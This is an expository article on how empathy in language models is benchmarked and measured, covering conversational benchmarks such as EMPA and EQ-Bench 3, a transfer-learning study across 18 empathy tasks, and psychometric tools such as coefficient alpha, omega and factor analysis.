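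Participants can misreport their feelings, but the argument is convincing for emotions. The design mostly tests whether a model can predict how someone reacted to a conversation, which is a different skill from replying well. The models also draft replies, but a separate language model judges them, so this part of the test relies on a proxy again. According to the AttuneBench results page, rankings change with the metric. The composite score weights emotion at 24%, evaluation at 49% and holistic judgements at 27%, and the page recommends reading the separate scores instead.

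### Whether the situation calls for empathy

Even good labels can't capture empathy if the situation gave people no reason to express it. Lahnala and colleagues rate conduciveness on a scale where 3 means that the setting doesn't change how much empathy a reader should expect, lower scores mean that it reduces the expectation, and higher scores mean that it increases it. On the empathy task, both raters gave a 5 to the conversations about news articles. Before talking, both participants had read the same upsetting article and written about their reactions, so they shared some knowledge and had already thought past their first response. Both raters gave a 1 to a set of tweets from India and Pakistan about the COVID-19 crisis. Social norms matter too, since people expect empathy in a mental health forum but not in a scientific article.

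Even a setting that favours a component of empathy may produce few examples of it, which limits what a benchmark can measure. In EPITOME's mental health forums, 66.4% of replies contain no emotional reaction and 84.4% contain no exploration. The average rating in Condolence is 1.54 out of 5.

Conduciveness was the hardest of the three criteria to apply. The two raters agreed on it much less than on the others, and each sometimes scored tasks differently even when the tasks used the same conversations. For EmpatheticDialogues, one rater gave 2 for the response intents and 1 for the emotion labels, and the other gave 4 and 3. The situation was identical, so the labels must have influenced the scores. The instructions allowed this, because raters were meant to consider the annotation criteria along with the setting. A benchmark team would do better to judge the setting and the annotation criteria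 separately, because otherwise a high conduciveness score could partly reflect good labels, which correspondence already covers.

It also helps to ask how conducive a situation is to each component, since a message that names the user's feeling leaves room for concern but little to infer. Some behaviour, such as noticing that a guess was wrong and changing course, can't appear in a single reply. Formánek and Sotolář describe testing single replies as the most typical way to evaluate empathy, and they used it themselves.

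### Empathy over a whole conversation

Zhang, Zhan and colleagues (2026) argue in *EMPA* that empathy is a process, which isolated replies don't show. A user's needs are hidden and change during the conversation. Replies can each look supportive while the conversation makes no progress or drifts away from what that particular user wanted. Datasets that cut dialogue into separate utterances lose the reversals and hidden motives of real support, and single scores tend to reward strong emotional language whether or not it helps. For example, Reply A would be fine as an opening, but the woman would probably stop writing by the fifth time she received it.

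Their alternative, published in March 2026, is a simulation with four roles. One language model plays a user with a fixed personality and history, and the model being tested talks to that user. A judge, also a language model, rates the replies every few turns. A director then decides whether to release another of the user's memories, change the pace or stop. The personas draw on real conversations. One is Lin Xiaoyue, 23, who has left her job to study for a graduate entrance exam and whose mock scores have stopped improving. She wants someone to affirm her decision. She doesn't need study tips, and slogans about hard work irritate her.

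Zhang and colleagues give every user three needs: to be understood (cognitive), to have their feelings recognised (affective), and to regain motivation and a sense of agency (proactive). Before the conversation, the judge rates nine indicators to estimate how far the user is from having each need met. This gives a point $P_0$ with three negative coordinates, where zero on all three would mean perfect balance. During the conversation the judge marks progress and regression separately for each need, and the net marks form a vector $\vec{v}_t$. The useful work done by a turn is the part of that vector which points from the user's current state towards balance:

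$$\Delta E_t = \vec{v}_t \cdot \frac{-P_t}{\lVert P_t \rVert}.$$

Suppose Lin Xiaoyue starts at $(-6, -12, -18)$, with the proactive need greatest. The direction towards balance is then about $(0.27, 0.53, 0.80)$. A reply that accurately restates her dilemma might score 1 point on the cognitive need alone, which adds 0.27 to the total work, while one that affirms her decision might score 1 point on the proactive need, which adds 0.80. An empty slogan that loses 2 points on every need subtracts about 3.2. These scores then move her to a new position, where the next calculation starts. A conversation succeeds if the total work passes a threshold and the user either ends close to balance or has received replies that stayed well aligned with the needs.

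The labels here match the components unusually closely. The judge has to quote evidence for every mark, and can both credit and penalise the same reply. The final score is much more abstract. It weights outcome at 40%, efficiency at 20% and stability at 40%, and each of these is an average of three further measures.

The leaderboard covers 16 models on 30 scenarios, half of them with users programmed to reject generic comfort. Scores can exceed 100. Claude 4.6 Opus scored 107.2, Gemini 3 Pro Preview 99.8, GPT-5.2 Pro 97.6, GPT-4o 33.7 and Qwen 3 8B 12.2. Gemini 3 Pro Preview and Seed 2.0 both scored about 104 for outcome, but Gemini scored roughly 103.5 for efficiency and Seed, which came sixth overall, only 59.8. Zhang and colleagues attribute Seed's low efficiency to repeated low-risk reassurance that delayed progress. All the models struggled most when a resistant user needed to regain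 motivation.

The published formula for how far the user's state improved assigns 50 to no change. Seven models, including GPT-4o at 18.7, scored below 30, which would mean that they left the simulated users considerably worse off on average. These low scores may reflect the marking as much as the models. The judge's instructions include the line "Negative scores are the norm, not the exception", and the judge deducts 2 points for a mild fault but adds 1 for competent work. A reply that recognises a feeling correctly but in slightly formulaic words can therefore score −1. Qwen 3 8B scored 85 for taking a direct path, well above DeepSeek V3's 58.6, presumably because a conversation that gets steadily worse also counts as direct.

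In one of two tests of the scoring, Zhang and colleagues kept the reply unchanged in 251 cases but altered what the persona needed. The score fell in 72.5% of them, by an average of 1.22 points but a median of only 0.17. This shows that the score depends on the persona, though a fall is partly built in because the persona's needs determine the direction used in the formula. All the replies also had positive initial scores, so a noisy judge would tend to score them lower the second time anyway.

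For the other test, the researchers replaced 98 replies with flattering, sloganeering or jargon-filled ones. The score fell in 81.6% of cases, by an average of 4.36. A simpler version that kept the judge's marks but dropped the geometry fell in 85.9% of cases. Its average fall was only 0.36, but the two versions may not share a scale, so little can be concluded from the difference in averages. When the score used only the strength of the reply and ignored its direction, it usually rose, which supports the researchers' warning about rewarding emotional intensity. The detailed marks seem to account for most of the score's ability to detect hollow replies, while the geometry matters more for assessing how well a reply fits the person.

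These results don't show that real people would feel better supported by the top-ranked models. In a small pilot, human annotators playing the personas disagreed too much for Zhang and colleagues to use the ratings as a standard. The researchers also don't report how the same models would rank on isolated replies, so we don't know how much testing whole conversations helps. The argument for testing whole conversations is still strong, because a loop of reassurance can't be seen in a single reply.

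### Three current benchmarks

The scores below apply Lahnala and colleagues' scales, with empathy as the construct, to three benchmarks that they did not rate. The scores come from an informal reading of the published descriptions, and another reader could easily set several of them a point higher or lower.

| Benchmark | Granularity | Correspondence | Conduciveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| EmoBench | 3 | 3 | 2 |
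| EQ-Bench 3 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| EMPA | 4 | 4 for the judge's marks, 2 for the total | 5 |

*EmoBench* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2024) is meant to measure emotional intelligence with 400 handwritten questions in English and Chinese. Its definition draws on psychological theory and divides emotional intelligence into emotional understanding and emotional application. The questions follow that division, so the benchmark would deserve a higher score for correspondence as a test of emotional intelligence than as a test of empathy. Emotional understanding overlaps with cognitive empathy, but neither part covers warmth or concern. Conduciveness is low because the model is answering an exam question about a character, and nobody in the exchange needs comforting. For empathy, EmoBench is best classed as adjacent.

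EQ-Bench has changed what it measures while keeping its name. *EQ-Bench* (Paech, 2023) asked models to predict how intensely characters in a dialogue would feel particular emotions. Scores correlated at .97 with MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, so they did little to separate emotional skill from general ability. EQ-Bench 3, the current version, uses role-play. Claude Sonnet 3.7 compares pairs of responses on eight criteria, and the leaderboard turns the results into an Elo score, a relative rating like those used in chess. One criterion is "demonstrated empathy", but the others include depth of insight, social dexterity and "overall EQ", so a model could climb the leaderboard through social skill without becoming more empathic.

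The leaderboard also has an "Empathy" column, scored from 0 to 10, which doesn't count towards the Elo score. It covers recognising, understanding and sharing other people's feelings, so it combines cognitive and emotional empathy in one number. Readers interested in the components would learn more by comparing the "Warm" and "Insight" columns, though neither was designed to measure one kind of empathy.

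The role-plays give models many chances to show empathy. According to LLM Stats' *EQ-Bench* page, the benchmark has 45 challenging scenarios, most with pre-written prompts over three turns. This is an improvement on a single message, but a pre-written user can't react. If the model misreads the situation in its first reply, the next message is the same as it would have been after a perfect reply. EMPA's simulated users do react, which is the main reason it scores higher here.

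A benchmark may not measure empathy even when its conversations strongly call for it. OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) describes a test built with more than 80 licensed mental health experts, using realistic conversations on topics ranging from everyday stress to supporting someone else. The benchmark is designed to evaluate whether responses are helpful and safe, and a response can be both and still sound cold.

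## An experiment on whether definitions and labels matter

The ratings of the 18 empathy tasks were preparation for an experiment. *The Practical Impacts of Theoretical Constructs on Empathy Modeling* (Lahnala, Welch and colleagues, 2025) tested whether training a model on one task first helped it learn another. The researchers expected tasks with similar constructs to help each other more. The study first came out in January 2025 as *The Muddy Waters of Modeling Empathy in Language*. It appeared under the new title, with the same abstract, that November at EMNLP, a major conference on language technology. The detailed figures below come from the January version.

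### Training on one task, then another

Transfer learning means reusing what a model learned on one task for another. The experiment used RoBERTa-base, an encoder from 2019 with about 125 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). An encoder turns text into a numerical representation but doesn't write replies. To get a label from it, researchers add a small final layer, called the prediction head, and train it on labelled examples.

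To save computation, Lahnala and colleagues kept RoBERTa's own parameters fixed and trained adapters, which are small extra layers between the existing ones. For each of the 18 tasks, they trained an adapter and a head on that task alone and used their score on unseen test texts as the baseline. They then took the adapter from one task (the intermediate task), discarded its head, stacked a new adapter and head on it, and trained this combination on another task (the target task). Each task served as the intermediate for the other 17, which makes 18 × 17 = 306 ordered pairs.

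With EPITOME's exploration labels as the target, the baseline F1 score was .79. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missed cases and false alarms. Training first on the distress scores in the News dataset raised F1 by about 6%, to .84, while training first on the emotions in EmpatheticDialogues lowered it by about 11%, to .70. For targets with numerical ratings, the score was the correlation between predicted and actual ratings. A bootstrap test, which recalculates a difference on many random resamples of the data, showed which changes were significant at the 5% level.

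### Predicting which pairs would help

The researchers then looked for properties of a pair that predict the percentage change. They used twelve, including three that compare the two tasks' ratings for definition, conduciveness and "link", their short name for correspondence. Seven more describe practical matters. Four record whether the vocabulary size and the number of texts, tokens (words or pieces of words) and labels rise, fall or stay the same. The other three cover the type of task, the source of the data (Reddit or Twitter, for example) and the setting, such as a conversation or an essay.

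The last two properties measure similarity. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text, and texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Lahnala and colleagues averaged the embeddings of each dataset's texts and compared the averages. They also compared task embeddings, which summarise the trained models instead of the texts. Earlier research on a wider range of language tasks had found both comparisons useful for guessing when training on one task would help with another.

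The researchers used support vector regression, a statistical method that can fit curved relationships, to predict the percentage change from these twelve properties. To test how much the prediction depended on each property, they shuffled that property's values among the pairs and measured how far $R^2$, the share of the variation that the prediction explains, fell. A large fall means that the property mattered to the prediction. They repeated the shuffling 50 times for each of ten regressions, each fitted to a different random part of the 306 pairs and tested on the rest.

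The method depends on three ratings, and the two raters agreed well on only two of them. Krippendorff's alpha measures agreement corrected for chance, and Spearman's correlation measures how similarly the raters ranked the tasks.

| Rating | Krippendorff's alpha | Spearman's correlation | Tasks with identical ratings | One point apart | Two points apart |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Definition | .86 | .91 | 12 | 6 | 0 |
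| Link | .83 | .89 | 11 | 6 | 1 |
| Conduciveness | .46 | .49 | 5 | 9 | 4 |

### What predicted the changes

Definition came out as the most important property and link as the next:

| Property of the pair | Fall in $R^2$ after shuffling |
|---|---|
| Definition | 0.399 ± 0.095 |
| Link | 0.292 ± 0.091 |
| Data source | 0.228 ± 0.068 |
| Language setting | 0.176 ± 0.067 |
| Conduciveness | 0.105 ± 0.055 |
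| Number of labels | 0.087 ± 0.042 |
| Type of task | 0.039 ± 0.025 |
| Number of texts | 0.028 ± 0.021 |
| Number of tokens | 0.026 ± 0.027 |
| Vocabulary | 0.023 ± 0.021 |
| Similarity of dataset embeddings | 0.001 ± 0.001 |
| Similarity of task embeddings | 0.000 ± 0.000 |

Lahnala and colleagues describe definition and link as significantly more predictive than the other properties. This is fair for definition, but the gap between link and data source is smaller than the uncertainty in either figure. They also write in the abstract that conduciveness has a significant impact, but call it relatively insignificant in the body of the article. Its low ranking is hard to interpret because noisy ratings predict poorly even when what they are meant to measure matters.

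These figures also have no direction, so they show that the regression's predictions depended on how the two definitions compared, but not that finer definitions led to better transfer. To support that claim, Lahnala and colleagues compare the direct, abstract and adjacent tasks.

### Gains were rare

Most of the intermediate training did not improve scores. In the published tables, which give scores to two decimal places, 41 of the 306 pairs beat the baseline, 42 matched it and 223 fell below it. Most of these differences are small, and few of the gains were statistically significant. Lahnala (2025) sums up the transfer experiments in her dissertation, *Operationalizing Empathic and Supportive Communication in Natural Language Processing*, as finding "little to no transferability".

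There are six tasks in each class, so each class supplied the intermediate task in 102 pairs and the target in 102. The 41 gains, significant or not, divide as follows:

| Class | Gains as the intermediate task | Gains as the target task |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 17 of 102 | 29 of 102 |
| Abstract | 11 of 102 | 2 of 102 |
| Adjacent | 13 of 102 | 10 of 102 |

Lahnala and colleagues' counts of significant results show a similar pattern. As intermediates, direct tasks produced the highest number of significant gains and did significant harm least often, though harm was common in every class. Direct tasks also gained most often as targets. No abstract target improved significantly. The only numerical gains among them were on EPITOME's exploration labels, in the example above, and on Condolence, which rose from .43 to .49 after training on the conversations about news articles.

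The advantage of direct targets comes mostly from one family of data. Of their 29 gains, 13 are for distress and 4 for empathy in the News dataset, and 9 are for empathy in conversations about the same news articles. The response intents in EmpatheticDialogues, which have the top correspondence score of 5, never beat their baseline after any of the 17 intermediate tasks. Neither did the 14 counsellor behaviours in the motivational interviewing data. If direct labels made a target easy to improve, these two tasks should have gained as well. Something about the news data may have helped, such as having numerical ratings to predict.

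### Half the training data

Expert labels are expensive, and in health care the conversations are also sensitive. Lahnala and colleagues therefore asked whether an existing empathy dataset could replace some of the labels a new project would need. They repeated the experiment with half of the target task's training data and compared the results with the baseline, which used all of it. They counted a result as a success if it was not significantly worse than the baseline.

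When used as intermediate tasks, the three classes succeeded at similar rates, except that direct tasks helped abstract targets somewhat more often. When used as targets, direct tasks were much more likely to show a drop in performance, possibly because several of them have many categories and halving the data leaves very few examples of the rarer ones. Lahnala and colleagues found no substantial evidence that direct tasks can make up for missing data.

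A bigger problem is that the comparison doesn't include a model trained on half the data with no intermediate task. If a task has 1,000 examples but needs only 500, a model trained on half of them would match the baseline whatever it had learned beforehand, and the match would look like a benefit of the intermediate task. A small test set also makes success easier, because a real loss may not reach statistical significance.

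### Does transfer show that a measure is valid?

The argument for treating transfer as evidence of validity resembles the one for convergent evidence. If two datasets both capture empathy, learning to predict one set of labels should help a model predict the other. But two datasets could also transfer well to each other because both sets of annotators rewarded politeness, even if neither dataset captures empathy.

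Poor transfer is just as hard to interpret. EPITOME's three mechanisms share the same posts, source and ratings for definition and link, but training on emotional reactions or on explorations lowered the score for interpretations from .63 to .56. The interpretation labels can still be valid, because recognising warmth and recognising an inferred feeling may be different skills, as EPITOME's definition implies. Good component labels might therefore transfer worse than vague overall ratings that all reflect the same general impression.

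Harm from earlier training isn't unique to empathy, either. *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (2026) reports that, across 24 pairs of dissimilar tasks such as sentiment analysis and machine translation, fine-tuning a model on one task generally made it worse at the other. That experiment measured the second task without retraining the model on it, so the declines aren't directly comparable to those Lahnala and colleagues found. Lahnala and colleagues didn't test any intermediate tasks unrelated to empathy. If training on film reviews had done as much harm as training on Condolence, the harm would be evidence about stacked adapters more than about definitions of empathy.

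The results do support a more practical conclusion, which is that a team can't assume a classifier trained on one "empathy" dataset will have a head start on another. This matters for benchmarks because some of them use this kind of classifier to score chatbot replies.

### Eighteen tasks are not 306 experiments

The 306 pairs are a smaller sample than they seem, because each task appears in 34 of them. A pair's result depends heavily on its target. Distress in the News dataset improved after 13 of its 17 intermediate tasks, while Condolence got worse after 16 of its 17. Lahnala and colleagues split the pairs at random, so pairs with the same target could end up in both the training and the test data. The regression could then predict a test pair's result fairly well from its target alone.

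The ratings would have made that easy. Each task has a different combination of average ratings for definition, link and conduciveness, except the three EPITOME tasks, which share one. The difference between two combinations therefore helps identify the pair of tasks. The number of texts and the vocabulary, by contrast, were available only as "up", "down" or "the same". Definition and link may rank so highly partly because they identify the tasks. A better test would hold out every pair involving one task, fit the regression to the rest, and check whether the ratings still predict the results for the held-out pairs.

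The similarity measures had a different limitation, because the similarity between two datasets is the same in both directions and the effect of training was not. In the News dataset, training on empathy raised the score for distress from .71 to .85, but training on distress lowered the score for empathy from .92 to .90. Similarity couldn't have predicted this, whereas a difference in ratings changes sign when the order is reversed. The result is therefore weak evidence that similar content doesn't matter, and it is no evidence that a precise definition does.

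A few bad training runs may also have strongly influenced the regression. After training on EPITOME's explorations, the score for emotions in EmpatheticDialogues fell from .39 to .04, while after training on any of the other 16 intermediate tasks it was between .36 and .38. After training on Condolence, the score for adherence to motivational interviewing fell from .83 to .40, while after training on any of the other 16 it was between .81 and .83. These drops look much more like failed training runs than clashes between concepts of empathy. By a rough calculation from the published scores, the .04 alone accounts for more than a quarter of the variance in percentage change, the regression's outcome variable.

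Repeating each run with different random starting values would show whether the collapses were accidents, but the tables have only one score per pair. The bootstrap test accounts for chance in which texts were in the test set, but not for chance in training. With 306 comparisons at the 5% level, about 15 would be significant by chance even if intermediate training had no effect.

The two raters agreed closely, but both knew the hypothesis and had worked on the same project, so they may have shared ideas about what a good definition looks like. Outside raters who had never seen the transfer scores could check the ratings and the three classes with little effort.

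### Repeating the experiment on current models

RoBERTa-base is tiny by current standards and, unlike a chatbot, classifies text rather than writing it. Nobody seems to have published a replication of the empathy experiment on current models, but research on transfer between other tasks gives some idea of what a replication might find.

Siboni and Rostami (2026), in *A helps B while B hurts A*, fine-tuned five Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters and a Mistral model with 24 billion. They generated eight types of task, such as definitions and questions that require several steps of reasoning, from the same 110 neuroscience papers. In earlier studies, each task usually came from its own dataset, so nobody could tell whether the task or the text caused a result. Lahnala and colleagues' experiment has the same problem.

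Even with the text held fixed, transfer between two tasks depended on which one the model was trained on. In the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, training on definitions in place of an average task raised accuracy on multi-step questions by 5.3 percentage points, while adding multi-step questions to the training mixture lowered accuracy on definitions by 1.9. Which tasks helped or harmed which others was similar across the five model sizes, with correlations of .76 to .92 between the largest model and the smaller ones. This makes the small size of RoBERTa-base somewhat less worrying, although even the smallest Qwen3 model is nearly five times as large and none of the tasks involved empathy. *Understanding Task Transfer in Vision-Language Models* (2025) reports that larger vision-language models benefited more from helpful tasks, with no consistent trend for harmful ones. A replication on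 large models might therefore find more gains than Lahnala and colleagues did and still find plenty of harm.

Ha, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran a more closely related experiment in *Empathy Is Steerable but Multi-Axial*, though it isn't a replication. They used EPITOME's labels to steer three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. For each mechanism, they compared a model's internal activity on 100 replies that showed it and 100 that didn't, then added the average difference to the model's activity while it wrote. This raised the score for the intended mechanism in all three models, but it also changed the scores for the others. In Llama-3.1-8B, steering towards exploration raised the exploration score by 0.57 on a scale from 0 to 2 and lowered the score for emotional reactions by 0.225. Asking a question may leave less room for sympathy in a short reply. If the mechanisms compete for space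 like this, training on one could hurt performance on another even when both have good labels.

Current models can label text from written instructions, which also allows a more direct test in which only the definition changes. *Do LLMs Adhere to Label Definitions?* (2025) tested models with correct definitions, definitions swapped from other labels, and lower-quality definitions. Performance differed clearly between correct and swapped definitions, and sensitivity to quality varied by model and task. GPT-4 sometimes declined to choose a label when the definitions conflicted. Changing the definition in the instructions can therefore change the labels, as it must if a finer definition is to improve them.

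A convincing experiment on empathy would have annotators rate the same conversations under randomly assigned instructions. One group would get a one-line definition and give a single rating. A second would get a detailed definition but still give a single rating, as Condolence's annotators did, and a third would rate each component separately. Comparing the groups would separate the effect of the definition from the effect of the labels. Lahnala and colleagues could only estimate these effects from datasets that differed in many other ways.

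Researchers could then train or instruct several current models with each set of labels and repeat the runs. Besides measuring transfer, they would need an outcome that did not come from the annotators, such as whether the people who received the replies felt understood. If models using the component labels predicted that outcome better in a new setting, this would be much stronger evidence for detailed definitions than any of the 306 pairs.

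## Combining several items into one measure

Even if a team rates each component separately, it has only one rating per component, which can be wrong for trivial reasons. A rater asked whether a reply takes the user's perspective might miss the one sentence that does, or might think that agreeing with the user is enough. Psychologists guard against this by asking several questions about each component and combining the answers. They call such a set of questions a multi-item instrument.

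### How errors average out

Classical test theory is the usual justification for combining items. It treats any test score, like the height readings described earlier, as a true score $t$ plus an error $e$.

The Personality Project textbook chapter *Classical Test Theory and the Measurement of Reliability* illustrates this with students who flip a coin before giving their age, then add a year for heads or subtract one for tails. Every answer is wrong, but the average of ten answers from the same student is typically off by about four months. The error shrinks with the square root of the number of answers, so halving it takes four times as many answers.

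Reliability is the share of the variation in observed scores that comes from variation in true scores. If errors are unrelated to true scores, the two variances simply add up, so

$$\text{reliability} = \frac{\sigma_t^2}{\sigma_t^2 + \sigma_e^2}.$$

Sijtsma and Pfadt (2021), in *Part II*, define the true score as the average a person would get over hypothetical independent repetitions of the same measurement. The word "true" is misleading because this average includes any error that recurs every time, such as a bonus for politeness. Adding more questions of the same kind won't remove that error.

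Researchers usually give a test only once, so they estimate its reliability from how strongly the items correlate with one another. For $k$ items with a mean correlation of $r$, standardised alpha is

$$\alpha = \frac{k\,r}{1 + (k-1)\,r}.$$

The formula follows from the variance of the items' total. If each item has a variance of 1, of which $r$ is shared with the other items, the shared parts reinforce each other and contribute $k^2 r$ to that variance, while the unshared parts partly cancel and contribute only $k(1-r)$. Alpha is the shared contribution divided by the total variance. With $r = .3$, alpha is .30 for one item, .56 for three, .79 for nine and .90 for 21.

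Cronbach named alpha in 1951, in *Coefficient Alpha and the Internal Structure of Tests*. He interpreted it as an estimate of the correlation between two tests whose items are drawn at random from the same pool. For a benchmark, this correlation indicates how well a ranking of models would hold with a new set of similar questions. Sijtsma and Pfadt instead treat alpha as a lower bound on reliability, a reading that Cronbach came to reject, according to *A Test Can Have Multiple Reliabilities*.

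### The same alpha for one trait or two

Suppose raters answer ten questions about each of many chatbots, five on its warmth and five on how well it identifies feelings. Questions within a group correlate at .6, and questions from different groups at .1. Of the 45 possible pairs of questions, 20 are within a group and 25 are across groups, so the mean correlation is .32 and alpha is .83. By the usual standards this is good. But a test whose ten questions all correlate at .32 has exactly the same alpha:

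| | Ten similar questions | Two groups of five |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation within each set of five | .32 | .60 |
| Correlation across the two sets | .32 | .10 |
| Alpha for all ten | .83 | .83 |
| Correlation between the two totals | .70 | .15 |

A chatbot's total score for warmth barely predicts its total score for identifying feelings, but alpha does not show this. Sijtsma and Pfadt explain that alpha depends only on the mean of the relationships between items, whereas the evidence that items form separate groups comes from how those relationships vary around the mean.

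*What Is Coefficient Alpha?* (Cortina, 1993) describes a more extreme simulation in which ten items drew on five unrelated factors and alpha was still .81. According to Cortina, an alpha of .80 also requires a mean correlation of .57 with three items but only .28 with ten, so a long questionnaire can reach an acceptable alpha even if its questions are only weakly related. Researchers still misread the statistic. *Cronbach's alpha in mathematics education research* quotes a study that took alphas of .90 to .92 as evidence that its survey measured one construct.

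### Loadings, omega and corrected correlations

Factor analysis is better suited to finding out how many things a test measures. With a single factor $F$, the model for item $j$ is

$$x_j = \lambda_j F + e_j.$$

If the items and the factor are standardised, an item's loading $\lambda_j$ is its correlation with the factor. The model then predicts that the correlation between two items is the product of their loadings. For example, if four items have loadings of .9, .8, .7 and .6, the first two should correlate at .72 and the last two at .42. If the observed correlations differ much from these products, one factor isn't enough to explain them.

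McDonald's omega estimates reliability from the loadings:

$$\omega = \frac{\left(\sum \lambda_j\right)^2}{\left(\sum \lambda_j\right)^2 + \sum \left(1 - \lambda_j^2\right)}.$$

For these four items it is $9/(9 + 1.7)$, or .84. Alpha is slightly lower because it doesn't account for some items measuring the trait better than others.

When a test has several factors, omega comes in two versions. *The Four-Dimensional Symptom Questionnaire (4DSQ) in the general population* defines omega-total as the share of variance due to all the common factors, and omega-hierarchical as the share due to the general factor alone. In the example with two groups of questions, if a general factor accounts for the correlation of .1 between the groups, omega-total is .90 and omega-hierarchical is .26, so only about a quarter of the variation in the overall score comes from what warmth and identifying feelings have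 in common.

The low correlation between the two totals could in principle be due to noise, since random error in either measure hides part of a real relationship. In 1904 Charles Spearman proposed a correction:

$$r_{\text{corrected}} = \frac{r_{xy}}{\sqrt{\text{reliability}_x \times \text{reliability}_y}}.$$

Each total of five questions has an alpha of .88, so the correction only raises the correlation from .15 to .17, and noise can't explain why it is so low. If each total had a reliability of only .20, the corrected correlation would be above .7, and the two totals could be poor measures of much the same trait. Schumacker notes in *Disattenuating Correlation Coefficients* that the correction doesn't improve the measures or what they can predict, and that it depends on good estimates of reliability. If alpha underestimates reliability, the correction overshoots and can even produce a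 correlation above 1.

### Building an instrument

*Best Practices for Developing and Validating Scales* sets out nine steps in three phases. Researchers first write items and check their content, then try them out and drop some, and finally test the finished scale. The list of components comes from the definition, and each component needs more items than the final scale will keep. In the primer *We Can Do Better*, one of the writers uses his own Anti-Fat Attitudes Scale as a warning. He and his co-author started and finished with five items, asked no experts to evaluate them, and didn't try them out on overweight people.

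Some instruments include reverse-worded items, such as "The reply ignores how the user feels," so a respondent who agrees with everything gets a middling score instead of a high one. But people misread negative statements, and disagreeing with one isn't always the same as agreeing with its opposite.

Experts then review the items. For *Advancing Environmental Health Literacy*, three experts who hadn't written any of the items checked them, and the researchers revised every item the experts didn't fully agree on. A pilot can reveal misunderstandings that experts overlook. In *The Family Involvement in Care Questionnaire*, people from the target population thought aloud as they answered.

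Pilot data also show which items fail to separate respondents. *Efficiency*, a chapter on designing AI benchmarks from Stanford AIMS Lab, gives a simple model of pass-or-fail items in which the information an item provides is $P(1-P)$, where $P$ is the respondent's chance of passing. This is .25 when $P$ is 50% and about .01 when $P$ is 99%. If every current chatbot says it is sorry to hear bad news, an item that tests for this is useless for ranking them, even if it is central to the definition of the trait.

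The next step is factor analysis. Researchers use exploratory analysis to find the number of factors in the data, and confirmatory analysis to test a structure they specified beforehand. They usually drop items that load weakly on their own factor or strongly on another. These choices may suit the peculiarities of one sample, so researchers need to test the structure on a new one. The environmental health team used data from public health students for the exploratory analysis of its scales and data from community members for the confirmatory analysis.

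### The Perth Empathy Scale

The Perth Empathy Scale is a 20-item questionnaire for people. Brett, Becerra and colleagues (2022), in *The Psychometric Assessment of Empathy*, define cognitive empathy as recognising another person's emotion and affective (emotional) empathy as sharing it. The scale has five items for each type of empathy with positive emotions and five for each with negative emotions. One cognitive item is "Just by seeing or hearing someone, I know if they are feeling sad." In the matching affective item, respondents rate how often another person's sadness makes them sad too. The other 18 items use the same two wordings for nine more emotions, including anger, embarrassment, calmness and pride.

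One researcher wrote the 20 items, the co-authors approved them, and all 20 stayed in the scale. The article doesn't mention a larger pool of items or any outside reviewers. None of the items is reverse-worded, so a habit of choosing high answers would raise every score. This is consistent with research that advises against reverse wording.

The first study had 316 respondents, after the team removed 17 who finished in under 40 seconds. The second had 331 students. In both, the team compared factor models it had chosen in advance. The table gives RMSEA, a measure of how badly a model fits. The team considered values below .08 acceptable.

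| Factors in the model | First study | Second study |
|---|---|---|
| One | .162 | .154 |
| Cognitive, affective | .094 | .091 |
| Cognitive, positive affective, negative affective | .077 | .080 |
| All four groups separate | .070 | .076 |

The four-factor model fitted best, but its positive and negative cognitive factors correlated at .97 in the first study and 1.00 in the second, so Brett and colleagues merged them and kept three factors. People who said they could recognise sadness also said they could recognise happiness, but sharing one of these emotions was less closely tied to sharing the other. The new sample supported the three-factor structure, although the fit was borderline.

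The evidence for a total empathy score is much weaker. Alpha for all 20 items was .89 and .88 in the two studies, but omega-hierarchical was only .58 and .51, so a general factor accounts for not much more than half of the variation in the total. The good fit of a model in which general empathy underlies the three factors adds little support, though the researchers count it as evidence, because a general factor with three loadings can normally reproduce the three correlations between the factors exactly. In the first study, this model fitted exactly as well as the one without general empathy, so the comparison couldn't favour either. The supposedly general factor was also almost identical to positive affective empathy, which loaded on it at .96 and 1.00, while cognitive empathy loaded at about .5. Another version, which connects the general factor directly to each item, fitted better in the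 first study but practically no differently in the second.

The repeated sentences are also a problem, because all the cognitive items share one and all the affective items share the other, so the wording may account for part of the split between them. A comparison with an older questionnaire is somewhat reassuring. The Perth cognitive score correlated at .62 with that questionnaire's cognitive scale and .19 with its affective scale, while the Perth affective score correlated at .27 with the cognitive scale and .50 with the affective scale. However, these are all self-reports, and Brett and colleagues didn't test whether people with high scores are any better at recognising emotions, or whether they would get similar scores a month later.

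### When the respondents are language models

The Perth researchers could look for factors because they had hundreds of people who might differ in empathy. In a study of how language models differ, each model is the equivalent of one person, and there are far fewer models. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, wrote 300 items about typical chatbot behaviour, such as adding unrequested disclaimers, and put each item to 25 models 30 times. This produced 225,000 answers from 25 respondents. In the main factor analysis, Contreras used 15 runs per model and weighted each run by 1/15, so that every model counted once.

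Repeated runs of a model aren't new subjects, just as asking one person the same questions a thousand times isn't a survey of a thousand people. *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling* (2026) found that runs of the same model were much closer to each other than to runs of other models. The remaining differences between runs of the same model may be mostly noise. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (2026) repeated a personality test with the same settings and found a correlation of about zero between sessions in a model's deviations from its own average openness score. Researchers who run a factor analysis on one model's runs therefore risk looking for structure in noise. An unweighted analysis of many runs from a few models makes the results seem far more certain than they are.

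Models from the same developer aren't fully independent, because they tend to share data and training methods. Contreras repeated the analysis, leaving out one developer's models each time. Most of the factor structure remained, but the verbosity factor changed considerably without OpenAI's four models.

Repeated runs are useful for measuring how a model usually answers a particular item. *Scale validation in applied health research* points out that psychologists can't return people to the state they were in before they answered a question. Researchers can ask a language model each question in a new conversation, so they can carry out the repetitions that are only hypothetical in classical test theory. But repetition only averages out the randomness in the answers, and doesn't remove effects specific to the item.

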